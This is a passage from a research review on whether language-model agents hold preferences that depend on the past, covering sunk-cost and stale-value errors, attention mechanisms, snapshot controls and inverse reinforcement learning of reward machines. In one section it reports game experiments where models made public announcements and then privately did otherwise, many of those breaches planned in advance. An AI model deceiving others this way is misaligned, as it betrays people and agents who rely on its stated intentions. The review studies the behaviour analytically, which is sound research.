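Liu and colleagues ran the game with 50 GPT-5 agents and asked each to forecast how many would join. Some agents saw no history, while others saw the results of earlier rounds, in which the price had steadily risen or fallen, or zigzagged with swings that narrowed or widened. The paths covered the same set of prices, so only their order differed. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) relative to the equilibrium number of participants.

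| Price path | Weak network effect (β = 0.25), shortest memory | Weak, longest memory | Strong network effect (β = 0.75), shortest memory | Strong, longest memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Narrowing zigzag | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Widening zigzag | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

With no history, the errors were 6.7 and 14.0. Remembering one round usually made the forecasts worse, while remembering many made them better.

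One round can mislead when turnout zigzags. With the strong network effect, the equilibrium turnout along the narrowing path is 0, 50, 10, 40, 20 and then 30. An agent that expected each turnout to repeat the last would be wrong by 10 to 50 people, compared with only 10 on a steady path.

These are errors in forecasts, and their effect on decisions to join could be much smaller. When β is 0.25, overestimating turnout by 16 people inflates the payoff by 4. Each of the 50 agents has a different θ, from 0 to 49, so this would change about four agents' decisions. When β is 0.75, an error of 18.7 people would change about fourteen.

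Liu and colleagues stress that economic theory treats past rounds as sunk, whereas the agents' forecasts depended on them. But the past is irrelevant only if every agent reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same. These agents did not, so earlier turnouts were evidence of what the others would do. Each agent also did not fully know the others' expectations, which are part of the present state. A longer memory made the forecasts more accurate, as expected if the agents were using the past as information. The experiment gives no reason to think they had a preference about past prices.

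### When the past should count

Suppose two people each have €20 to spare and a neighbour who could use it. One of them borrowed €20 from her neighbour last week and promised to repay it. Most people think this gives her an extra reason to hand over the money, even if the neighbour has forgotten the loan and nobody else knows about it. Similarly, a driver who has dented a parked car has more reason than a passer-by to pay for the repair.

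These reasons come from the past, and many ethical views endorse them. Someone who cares only about consequences can often agree that a promise should be kept, because breaking promises damages trust, but that reason concerns the future and disappears if nobody will ever find out. An agent that keeps its promise even then has a history-dependent preference. This need not be a mistake, since the agent may knowingly give up €20 for something it values.

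MoralLedger's shifts are harder to defend this way. Alex's deed last week, whether good or bad, neither entitles Alex to the utility company's €30 nor creates a debt to the company. If the model is deciding what Alex ought to do, its answer should be the same in both cases.

Promises are therefore a fairer place to look for a history-dependent preference that makes sense. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2, while an expensive one gives $10 and costs $8. Switching to the expensive dish gains a diner:

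(10 − 5) − (8 − 2)/5 = $3.80

This holds whatever the others order, although everyone is better off if all order cheap ($3 each) than if all order expensive ($2 each). The prompt included the model's own public announcement and those of the others, and the model then had to make its actual choice in private.

Across the games, the models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time. They did this more often when doing so helped them without harming the group (72.9% of opportunities) than when it helped them at the group's expense (38.4%).

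That sounds like widespread promise-breaking, but the researchers had assigned the announcements themselves, and the rules told the models to maximise their payout. There was also no comparison without a promise. We can work out roughly what indifference would look like, though. A model that ignored its own announcement would choose the same action whatever it had announced. It would depart from the announcement half the time in the three games with two actions, and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six. If every announcement occurs equally often and each game counts equally, the average is:

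(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 ≈ 66.7%

GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% with three, four and five players, exactly the rate expected if its promise made no difference. Most of the other models had somewhat lower rates, and Qwen3-30B's was far lower at 29.4%. Those models may give a promise some weight, or they may only tend to repeat an action that the prompt has just mentioned. Their written reasons offer little support for the first explanation, because they barely acknowledged most broken promises, if at all.

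In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents make their own announcements and play ten rounds in groups of five. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone is paid according to the least effort anyone makes, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost. Across the games, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

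These rates are a poor guide to whether a promise binds an agent. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke its word in 98.4% of cases by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which benefited the group. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played together, they began by announcing cheap and ordering expensive. By the fourth round they were announcing expensive too, so they had become honest without changing their orders. Where agents broke their word most often, the agent had already planned more than 90% of the breaches privately. In those cases it never intended to do what it announced, so it wasn't reconsidering a commitment. Repeated rounds also give even a purely forward-looking agent a reason to build trust.

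The Diner's Dilemma would make a good matched-state test if played once, with no instruction to maximise the payout. One copy of a model would have promised to order the cheap dish, another would have promised nothing, and a third would be told that another diner had made that promise. The other diners' announcements would be the same each time. The tester could vary the gain from ordering the expensive dish. If the copy that had promised kept ordering the cheap dish until the gain reached $3, while the other two switched at $1, keeping its promise would be worth about $2 to it.

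## How much of this is failure to work out the present state?

Two copies of a travel assistant are deciding whether to buy a €70 train ticket for travellers who each have a budget of €80. The first traveller set that budget at the start, while the second began with €50 and raised it later. Each copy's only goal is to stay within the present budget, so both should buy the ticket. But if the second copy mistakenly uses the old €50 budget in one run out of five, it will buy only 80% of the time, while the first always buys. This 20-point gap comes only from misreading the budget, but a tester could easily conclude that the earlier, smaller budget had made the second copy thrifty.

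Working agents do make mistakes like this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps using old column names in database queries after someone renames the columns. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, describes agents that click where something used to be because the screen changed while they were choosing an action. These agents needed to look again, but an agent can also go wrong when the update is visible.

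### Answering with an old value

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a dialogue in which a user says that visual material works best for learning, then switches to reading, and later adds that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When the user asks for the latest choice, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answers "visual", while GPT-4o answers correctly. Guo and colleagues use the term "stale binding" for Qwen's mistake, in which the model returns an earlier value of the right variable.

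To separate the effect of updates from that of length, they also filled the space between updates with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the value never changed, but got worse as updates accumulated in lists of the same length. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the variable in question. In another test with 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right.

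Newer reasoning models failed when each update depended on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs of 2,048 operations for a simulated warehouse or software-release system. The system had 16 slots holding one item each, and every operation moved the items in two, three or four slots around a cycle. Only operations marked as committed and as part of the production system counted. The model then had to name the item in one slot.

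| Model | Correct with the full log | Correct with the present contents stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Nine of Opus 4.8's failures were answers that hit the output limit, and the other 13 were wrong answers. In one of the wrong answers, the model correctly traced an item backwards through 210 moves before making a mistake. An error rate of 0.3% per move would cause a mistake in nearly half of traces that long.

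These errors may have a different cause from the mistake in the dialogue. All 13 wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot before, but almost any wrong answer would, because nearly all sixteen items pass through every slot over hundreds of moves. A pilot with four logs suggests that the hard part is picking out the relevant moves. GPT-5.6 Sol got none of the four right, but it got all four right when Guo and colleagues either cancelled the operations that didn't affect the answer or kept the whole log and inserted an accurate list of the contents before the last 512 operations.

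Reasoning models had much less trouble with more ordinary updates. In one planning task, an assistant tracked six projects' requirements, some of which the user later changed or withdrew. It then had to book the cheapest venue, or the cheapest combination of venue, caterer and shuttle, that met the current requirements. In another task, it scheduled sessions from a log of changes. The histories contained 24 or 96 instructions. Out of 96 prompts with the full history, GPT-5 made the best decision in 92, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 88. Every decision that could be scored was optimal, and the remaining answers were missing or unusable.

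Most experiments on sunk costs, ownership and past actions describe the past in a few sentences, so misreading the present state is unlikely to explain their results. Misreading is a more plausible explanation when an agent works from a long record, as one did after ten dead-end searches.

### How old values outweigh the current one

A recurrent agent may have lost a fact from its memory, but these models still held the current value when they answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a linear decoder to identify the current value among 21 candidates from a model's activity just before the answer. When the model gave an old value, the decoder still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. When they shuffled the labels as a control, that probability was 3 to 6%.

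The mistake seems to arise in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a transformer's next output. Each piece gets a score, and the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that k old values all have the same score and the current value's score is higher by Δ. Ignoring the rest of the text, the current value's weight is:

1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ))

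If Δ is about 1.1, the current value gets three times as much weight as any single old value. Its share of the total weight is therefore 75% with one old value, 50% with three and 25% with nine, even though its own score never changes.

In the simplified one-layer transformer that Guo and colleagues analysed, these weights are also the chances of copying each value. A model that always gave the likeliest answer would still be right in this example, since no single old value beats the current one. For such a model to fail, an old value has to score higher, and position can bring that about. Many transformers encode distance in a way that makes scores rise and fall as the text gets longer. In a toy case, the score of a value d tokens back is:

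cos(2πd/10)

A current value 1 token back is then favored over an old value 5 tokens back by odds of about 6 to 1. After five more tokens, the odds reverse, even though the current value is still more recent.

Measurements of attention fit this account better in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones, after adjusting for length. In Llama, the difference was about 1 point and could be zero.

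Changing the attention directly is a better test. Guo and colleagues used a program to find the current and old values in each dialogue. In selected parts of the network, they added β to the current value's attention score and subtracted β from the old values' scores. In the example with nine old values, a β of 1.1 would raise the current value's weight from 25% to 75%. For comparison, they stated the current value just before the question and left the attention alone. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

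| Model | No change | Attention redirected | Current value stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The researchers adjusted β to each dialogue for the first five models but used a fixed β for the last two, which did almost nothing for the largest model. In the first five, redirecting attention at random positions or in random parts of the network helped less, so the targeting mattered. The program needed the current value in advance, so the method is more useful as a test of the explanation than as a practical repair.

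The last column matters most for experiments on history because stating the present value while leaving the dialogue in place is a snapshot control. This control doesn't always work, since Llama 3.1 8B still gave a wrong answer 35% of the time with the correct one in its context.

### Taking the history away

In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) tested how deleting the record changed the choices of models that were trying to improve an agent for operating phone screens. In each of 30 rounds, a model chose one of 40 possible edits to the agent's set-up, and the edit stayed only if it raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. The model could see which edits had failed. Retesting a failed edit on the same set-up always gave the same result, so proposing it again wasted a round. Yet 329 of 924 proposals (36%) repeated an edit that the record showed as rejected.

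When Chen and colleagues emptied the record at 120 of these decision points, the share of repeats rose from 30% to 51%. The models evidently tended to choose the same edits even with no sign of having tried them. On average, the record reduced repeats, but its effect varied by model. Compared with an empty record, the history lowered repeats by 57 points for Gemma 4 and 36 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, but raised them by 31 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

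Deleting the record also deletes the fact that the edits failed, which is useful information about the present. A more informative version kept the history and added a sentence listing the edits that were already in use or had failed. Repeats fell to 9%, 16 points lower than with a neutral list of the same edits. The record already contained this information, so the models had apparently used it poorly. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to choose something else. Adding "Do not propose any of them" reduced repeats to 3%.

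In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for good chemical recipes by choosing batches of experiments in areas such as protein design. The models kept picking candidates that differed little from those already tried, which were listed in the prompt, even though they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. In one version, they could also use a statistical tool that learned from all the results and estimated the uncertainty about each candidate.

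When Akke and colleagues removed the earlier results from the prompt but kept the tool, the models explored much more. Their choices were about as uncertain as those of Thompson sampling, but their performance did not clearly change. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models had lacked the ability to explore rather than the inclination. They support this with the finding that telling a model to explore changed none of their measures of exploration. But without the history, the tool was the models' only source of information about the earlier results, so it may account for some of the change.

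Both experiments removed facts about the present along with the past. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem. Its models revised a text until it met exact requirements, such as a set number of words. After each draft, a checker listed everything still wrong. At points where a model had repeated an earlier failed draft, the researchers deleted the earlier dialogue but kept the current draft and the checker's report.

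| Model | Increase in moving on to a new draft | Increase in final success | Final success without the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 points | 10.8 points | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 49.2 points | 5.0 points | 8.3% |

The models had a full account of what was wrong whether or not they saw the earlier dialogue, so misreading the state is an unlikely explanation. They may have copied text already in their context. However, the effect was not consistent. In other models and tasks, deleting the dialogue changed the rate of moving on by between −61 and +36 points.

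Deleting dialogue also shortens the prompt, but the shorter length may not be the main cause of such effects. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), replacing a model's earlier replies with neutral text changed its later results even when the new text was the same length. Some runs improved and others got worse.

### Knowing the state and acting on it

An agent can have the right facts about the present and still fail to act on them. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasional messages told the models that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so they had to work that out from the history. The table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule, using 400 saved situations per model.

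| Added before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The accurate table, a snapshot control, helped less than reasoning did. With the table, the models also attempted more than twice as many moves, so the number of broken rules rose from 21 to 32 for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B (21 to 20). Reasoning seems to help a model both work out the facts and apply the rule to them.

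Qwen3-8B's actions followed its reasoning even when the reasoning was wrong. When a file had become locked, the model moved it in 4 of 122 situations after its own reasoning, and in 39 after Mouseli and Moayedi substituted reasoning from a version of the history in which the file was unlocked.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, published in October 2026, offers a way to check whether the belief or the choice is at fault. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b made 3,194 moves in a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves, so differences in its record can't explain its errors. The researchers estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and the value it placed on each state from its choices. If the model takes action a, the belief-action gap is:

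R = max over a′ of E[g(next state after a′)] − E[g(next state after a)]

Here g is the value of a state, and E is the average over the model's belief about where it is. For example, an agent might assign an 80% probability to a door being on its right. Going right is worth 10 if the door is there and 0 if it isn't, while going up is worth 4 either way. Going right is therefore worth 8 on average, and an agent that goes up has a gap of 4 because it chose badly given its belief. An agent given the door's location could average 8.8, so uncertainty about the state accounts for a further loss of 0.8.

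When gpt-oss-20b had to answer without reasoning, the average gap between its beliefs and actions was 0.467. After reasoning, the gap was 0.268, but the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The beliefs that the researchers could decode had become less precise, so more precise beliefs about the grid don't explain the smaller gap. In three cases, the model chose to move into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate prompt that the wall blocked its way. As the model reasoned, its favoured action changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of six reported facts was correct.

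The size of the gap is less certain than these examples. The estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in estimating the model's values.

### What a snapshot control can settle

The warehouse experiment replaced the log with a statement of the present contents. This is a good way to show that a model can answer the question once it knows the state, but it also removes the effect of any preference the model may have about the past.

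To test for such a preference, the tester must also tell the agent its past. The second travel assistant could read: "The budget is €80. Until yesterday it was €50." The first would read that the budget had always been €80. Neither would have to work out the budget or its history from a long conversation.

| What the copies read | Could misreading the budget cause a gap? | Could a preference about the past cause a gap? |
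|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | Yes | Yes |
| The present budget alone | No | No |
| The full conversation, then the present budget | Yes, if they ignore the update | Yes |
| The present budget and a line about the past | Very unlikely | Yes |

If the gap appears with the full conversation but disappears in the last version, it came from the conversation record. The agent may have misread the budget, or the conversation's length or wording may have swayed it, but knowing about the earlier €50 was not enough to change its choice. If the gap remains in the last version, the agent may have a preference about the past. It may also be taking the earlier €50 as a sign that the traveller would rather spend less, or failing to act on a budget it has read correctly.

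The tester should also check that the copies use the snapshot, for example by changing the stated budget to €60. If they still buy the €70 ticket just as often, any gap that remains could still come from misreading the present state.

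## Can an observer recover a history-dependent reward from behaviour?

A matched-state test can show that one choice depends on the past, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. To infer that, an observer can watch the agent in many situations and try to find a reward that would make all of its choices optimal. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy.

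Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent always walks straight to an office and stays there. A reward of 1 for each step in the office explains this, but so does a reward of 100, or a penalty for each step spent elsewhere. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every action optimal. The observer can also add extra reward for progress without changing which actions are best, as long as it adds up to the same total on every route. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and may pick the one that makes the observed actions best by the widest margin, or start with a prior over rewards and update it based on the behaviour.

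The ambiguity gets much worse if there is no limit on how the reward can depend on the past. Shah's construction, which gives an agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever it would have done anyway, then fits any behaviour. To learn anything, the observer has to restrict the search, for instance to reward machines with only a few states.

### Two turns in one corridor

The three-square corridor described earlier has the mail room on the left and the office on the right. New mail arrives after every delivery, the task never ends, and the agent can only turn back at either end. In the middle square, the agent goes left before collecting the mail and right afterwards.

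Suppose that the reward depends only on the agent's square and action, that the agent knows everything relevant, and that it maximises a discounted total with no deadline. Let Q(left) and Q(right) be the best totals it can get after each turn in the middle square. A visit to the mail room changes neither number. For each turn to be strictly better than the alternative when the agent makes it, we would need:

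Q(left) > Q(right)
Q(right) > Q(left)

No reward can satisfy both. A reward of zero makes both turns optimal, but only as ties. (With a deadline, the values could change with the time left, so an agent might turn left early and right late without caring about mail.)

The two-state reward machine for delivering mail can explain both turns if it pays 1 for each delivery and then returns to u₀ instead of ending the task. Let V be the value of standing in the middle square in u₀, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best route earns the reward on the third move and is back in the middle after the fourth, so:

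V = 0.9² + 0.9⁴V ≈ 2.36

The other values follow in the same way:

| Machine state in the middle square | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no mail yet) | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| u₁ (mail collected) | 2.36 | 2.91 |

A Markov reward can produce the same values if the observer adds "has mail" to the state and assigns 1 to entering the office with mail. Watching ordinary deliveries therefore cannot show which of the two rewards the agent has. An experimenter could find out by slipping mail into the bag of an agent that has not yet been to the mail room. An agent rewarded for delivering mail will turn right, while one rewarded for visiting the mail room and then the office will still turn left.

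### Searching through reward machines

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a way to infer a reward machine from behaviour alone. The observer knows how the world works, which labels (such as "office") the machine responds to, which reward values are possible and how many states the machine has, and considers every machine of that size. In the corridor, a machine with two states and three labels (mail room, middle, office) has six transitions. Each leads to one of two states and gives a reward of 0 or 1, so there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible machines.

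Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs only a list of states and actions. Topper and colleagues also record λ, the sequence of labels the agent met before each action. They run λ through a candidate machine R to find its current state, which turns the task into an ordinary MDP, and compute the best achievable value Q of each action. They assume that the agent favours better actions but sometimes slips:

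P(a | s, λ, R) = exp(αQ(s, λ, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(αQ(s, λ, a′))

A higher α means fewer slips. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a machine given the behaviour D is then:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, λᵢ, R)

Suppose α is 5 and the agent in the corridor makes ten deliveries without a wrong turn. Under the two-state machine, it turns left before collecting the mail with probability 90% and right afterwards with probability 94%, so the probability of all twenty turns is about 0.2. A Markov reward on position has to give "left" the same probability every time. The best fit is 50%, which gives the twenty turns a probability of about one in a million. Ten deliveries therefore favour the machine by about 200,000 to 1, before taking the prior into account.

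The prior, P(R), assigns higher probability to simple machines, in which most labels give no reward and leave the machine's state unchanged. Larger tasks have too many possible machines to check one by one, so Topper and colleagues search with simulated annealing. The search starts with a random machine, changes some of its transitions at random and compares the new machine with the old one. It always accepts a better machine and occasionally accepts a worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a machine that is better only than similar ones. As the search goes on, the changes get smaller and moves to worse machines become rarer.

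To test the result, they trained a new agent on the inferred reward in each of three grid worlds and compared its average reward with the demonstrator's.

| Task | Demonstrator | New agent | Inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, drying off first if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 | Wrong about charging while wet |
| Bring coffee to the office without stepping on decorations | 0.55 | 0.68 | Correct |
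| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 1.37 | 2.0 | One error that does not affect the best route |

The new agents could beat the demonstrators because the researchers had made the demonstrators imperfect. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is right. In the charging task, the demonstrator rarely charged while wet, so its behaviour contained little evidence that charging while wet earns no reward, and the inferred reward machine wrongly rewards it. The new agent still got the maximum score because its best route had no water on it. If that route were flooded, the agent would have no reason to stop for a towel before charging.

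Topper and colleagues write that their method compares favourably with one published by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues in 2017, which can infer only goals that are either met or not. They did not run the earlier method on these tasks, so there is no evidence on which method is more accurate. The comparison is about speed. The earlier method has to compare every pair of hypotheses, which was manageable with the 930 in the original work but would take weeks or months with millions.

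### How much behaviour is enough?

A search can find a reward machine that fits without showing that it is the only one. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, worked out how much an observer needs to see to tell whether any other machine fits. Their observer knows how likely the agent is to take each action in every square after every possible sequence of labels, up to some length. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it tries every action at least sometimes.

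If two sequences end in the same square but lead to different action probabilities, the machine must be in different states after them. In the corridor, "middle" and "middle, mail room, middle" are such a pair. Each pair is in effect a matched-state test that found a difference in behaviour. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical constraints, then finds the smallest machine that puts the two sequences in each pair into different states. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, applied to squares and machine states together, recovers the rewards.

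Let |S| be the number of squares and u the largest number of states the machine might have. Shehab and colleagues proved that sequences of this length are enough:

|S| × u²

To see why, we can run the true machine and a candidate side by side as the agent moves. There are at most |S| × u × u combinations of the agent's square and the two machines' states. A history longer than this must reach some combination twice, and removing the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter history with the same ending. So if a long history exposes an error in the candidate, a shorter one does too. For the corridor, 12 steps are enough.

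The observer recovers a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that an optimal agent would act the same way under either after any history that can occur in that world. The two machines may still give different rewards.

In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. For a patrol of four rooms on a grid of 16 squares, the formula gives 256 steps, but six steps were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their states. With a hallway between the rooms, the agent took longer to reach each stage, and the researchers used sequences of nine steps. They also recovered the machine for a task in which a robot stacks three blocks into three arrangements in a set order.

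Another block-stacking task left much more ambiguity. The robot had to build arrangement a and then b without passing through d. If it succeeded, it earned 1 at every step from then on. If it passed through d, it earned 0.2 and then nothing more. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random, and its later behaviour didn't show whether it had succeeded or failed. With four machine states allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. With three, it found only one, apart from versions that only renamed its states, but that machine was smaller than the true one.

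### Raw states and well-chosen questions

In the patrol experiment, the observer knew in advance which squares belonged to which room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this information. The observer sees only the sequence of squares and the probability of each action after it, and has to infer the labels along with the reward machine. Sequences of the same length, |S| × u², are still enough.

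They tested this on the patrol and on a warehouse task in which a robot repeatedly picks up and drops off goods while avoiding a danger zone. Nine-step sequences were enough in both tasks to recover the machine and the grouping of squares, up to renaming. But on the patrol, this meant 382,000 trajectories and 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to distinguish.

Choosing which histories to compare makes the problem much smaller. The active version samples the machines that still fit and looks for two histories that end in the same square but split the sample, so that about half of the machines reach the same state after both histories and the rest reach different states. It then checks how the agent would act after each history. If the actions differ, it rules out the machines that reach the same state, which are about half of the sample.

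In the patrol task, the researchers started with all sequences of up to six steps, which left 1,152 candidates. They then asked about 250 pairs for each extra step. With the larger of two sample sizes, they had reached the right answer by 13 steps in 29 of 30 trials. Randomly chosen questions still left an average of 378 candidates at that point.

A tester can easily put such questions to software by giving a copy of the agent any history. The guarantees are harder to carry over, because they require an agent that is optimal for some small machine and sees the whole state, and an observer who knows the agent's exact action probabilities. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the published version of the earlier work, relaxes the last condition by extending the results to a set of demonstrations.

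### Learning from comparisons

An observer can also ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. Developers use such comparisons to train reward models, which then stand in for human judgement during reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most of this work assumes that people judge a trajectory by adding up a Markov reward for each step. If R(τ) is that sum, the usual formula is:

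P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))]

Suppose a person watches two clips of the corridor. In one, the agent starts in the middle, goes to the mail room, comes back, goes to the office and comes back. In the other, it visits the office first. Both clips contain the same four combinations of square and action, so every Markov reward on position gives them the same total and predicts that the person will choose each clip half the time. But someone who wants the mail delivered will always choose the first clip.

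*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) handles such cases with a hidden state that builds up as the person watches, so that the reward for a step can depend on earlier ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a transformer to compute a history-dependent reward r_t for each step and a weight w_t for how much that step matters. It then replaces R(τ) with:

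Σ_t w_t r_t

It is hard to find a clean test of whether these models predict people's held-out choices better than Markov models do. Even clearly better predictions would be hard to interpret, because a model with memory can make up for information missing from the recorded state, such as whether the agent is carrying mail. A fair test would include everything visible in the recorded state, train both models on the same comparisons, and test them on new pairs of clips that show the same steps in a different order.

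Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, obtained guarantees by making stronger assumptions. In their algorithm, REMAP, a teacher ranks sequences of events. REMAP assigns two histories to the same machine state until it finds a continuation after which the teacher ranks them differently. It then proposes a machine, and the teacher either accepts it or provides a sequence the machine gets wrong, with the correct value. If the true machine has n states and k possible values, REMAP finds it after at most n + k − 1 proposals.

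A teacher that cannot inspect a proposed machine can test it on random sequences instead. The first proposal needs 369 sequences, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before, to keep the chance of accepting a machine that is wrong more than 1% of the time below 5%. On 14 tasks in the office grid and a world modelled on Minecraft, the share of exactly correct machines approached 100% as the teacher tested more sequences. But the teacher was a program that never contradicted itself and supplied the correct value for every error, neither of which human judges do reliably.

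### Trained agents with unknown goals

It is also hard to find a case in which researchers fitted a history-dependent reward to a trained deep network or language model whose objective they did not know. In the grid worlds, they chose the reward machine themselves and computed the agent's behaviour from it. The published paper by Shehab and colleagues also uses data from experiments with mice, whose true reward is unknown. However, mice are not trained networks, and nobody can check the recovered machine against the true reward.

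*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a tool for probing reward models learned from human feedback. The closest evidence on our question comes from *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, which estimated what gpt-oss-20b valued in the key-and-door grid. Those estimates predicted fewer than half of the model's new moves, even after it had reasoned.

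In a control experiment in a grid with four rooms, the researchers replaced the model's own moves with optimal ones and fitted the values again. Accuracy on new cases rose from 45% to 96%, which suggests that the fitting method was not the main problem. The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to fit a consistent set of values, but the model's choices did not closely follow such a set.

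This work can't show whether the model's preferences depended on its past, because the model never saw its earlier moves. An observer who recorded only the agent's position, and not whether it held the key, might well have inferred a history-dependent reward, since a competent agent goes to the key before the door.

### The same turns for other reasons

All these methods assume that the agent's behaviour is at least roughly good for some reward, and a habit can break that assumption. An agent that alternates between left and right in the middle of the corridor makes the same turns as the one delivering mail. Topper and colleagues' formula allows for random slips, but it would treat this regular pattern as evidence of a goal. Trained networks have habits too, such as the bandit players that repeated their choices more than their beliefs seemed to justify. An observer could tell the two agents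 apart by swapping the mail room and the office and letting each agent know, because only the one delivering mail would reverse its turns.

Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, worked on an easier problem, in which the learner also sees the rewards. The learner can then learn even random rewards, such as when coffee is too weak to earn a reward 10% of the time. They also proposed building a machine that represents a given policy, to help explain an agent's behaviour. Such a machine could describe the alternating agent's behaviour perfectly, but that would not make it a description of the agent's reward.

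An observer can also mistake a change in the agent's beliefs for a history-dependent reward. Suppose there is no mail, the office door needs a code, and the code is on a sign in the left-hand room. An agent that only wants to be in the office will turn left before reading the sign and right afterwards. Its reward depends only on its position, but the earlier proof doesn't apply, because the value of turning right depends on whether the agent knows the code. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the code from the start will infer a reward for visiting the left-hand room first. Telling the agent the code would reveal the mistake, since the agent would then go straight to the office.

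Shehab and colleagues distinguish between needing memory because the state is uncertain and needing it because of the task's structure. Their method recovers that structure but assumes there is no uncertainty about the state. A working language-model agent usually needs memory for both reasons, and it may also misread the present state when its record is long. An observer would therefore need to estimate the agent's beliefs and reward together, and an error in one estimate can hide an error in the other.

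The observer also has to decide what to record. An observer can list every nine-step history in a grid of 16 squares, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible histories after two tokens. The observer therefore has to reduce the record to a few events, such as "promised to pay" or "bought a ticket". If the record leaves out the reason an agent avoids a hotel, such as a cancelled booking, the fitted machine may wrongly penalise returning to places the agent has already visited.
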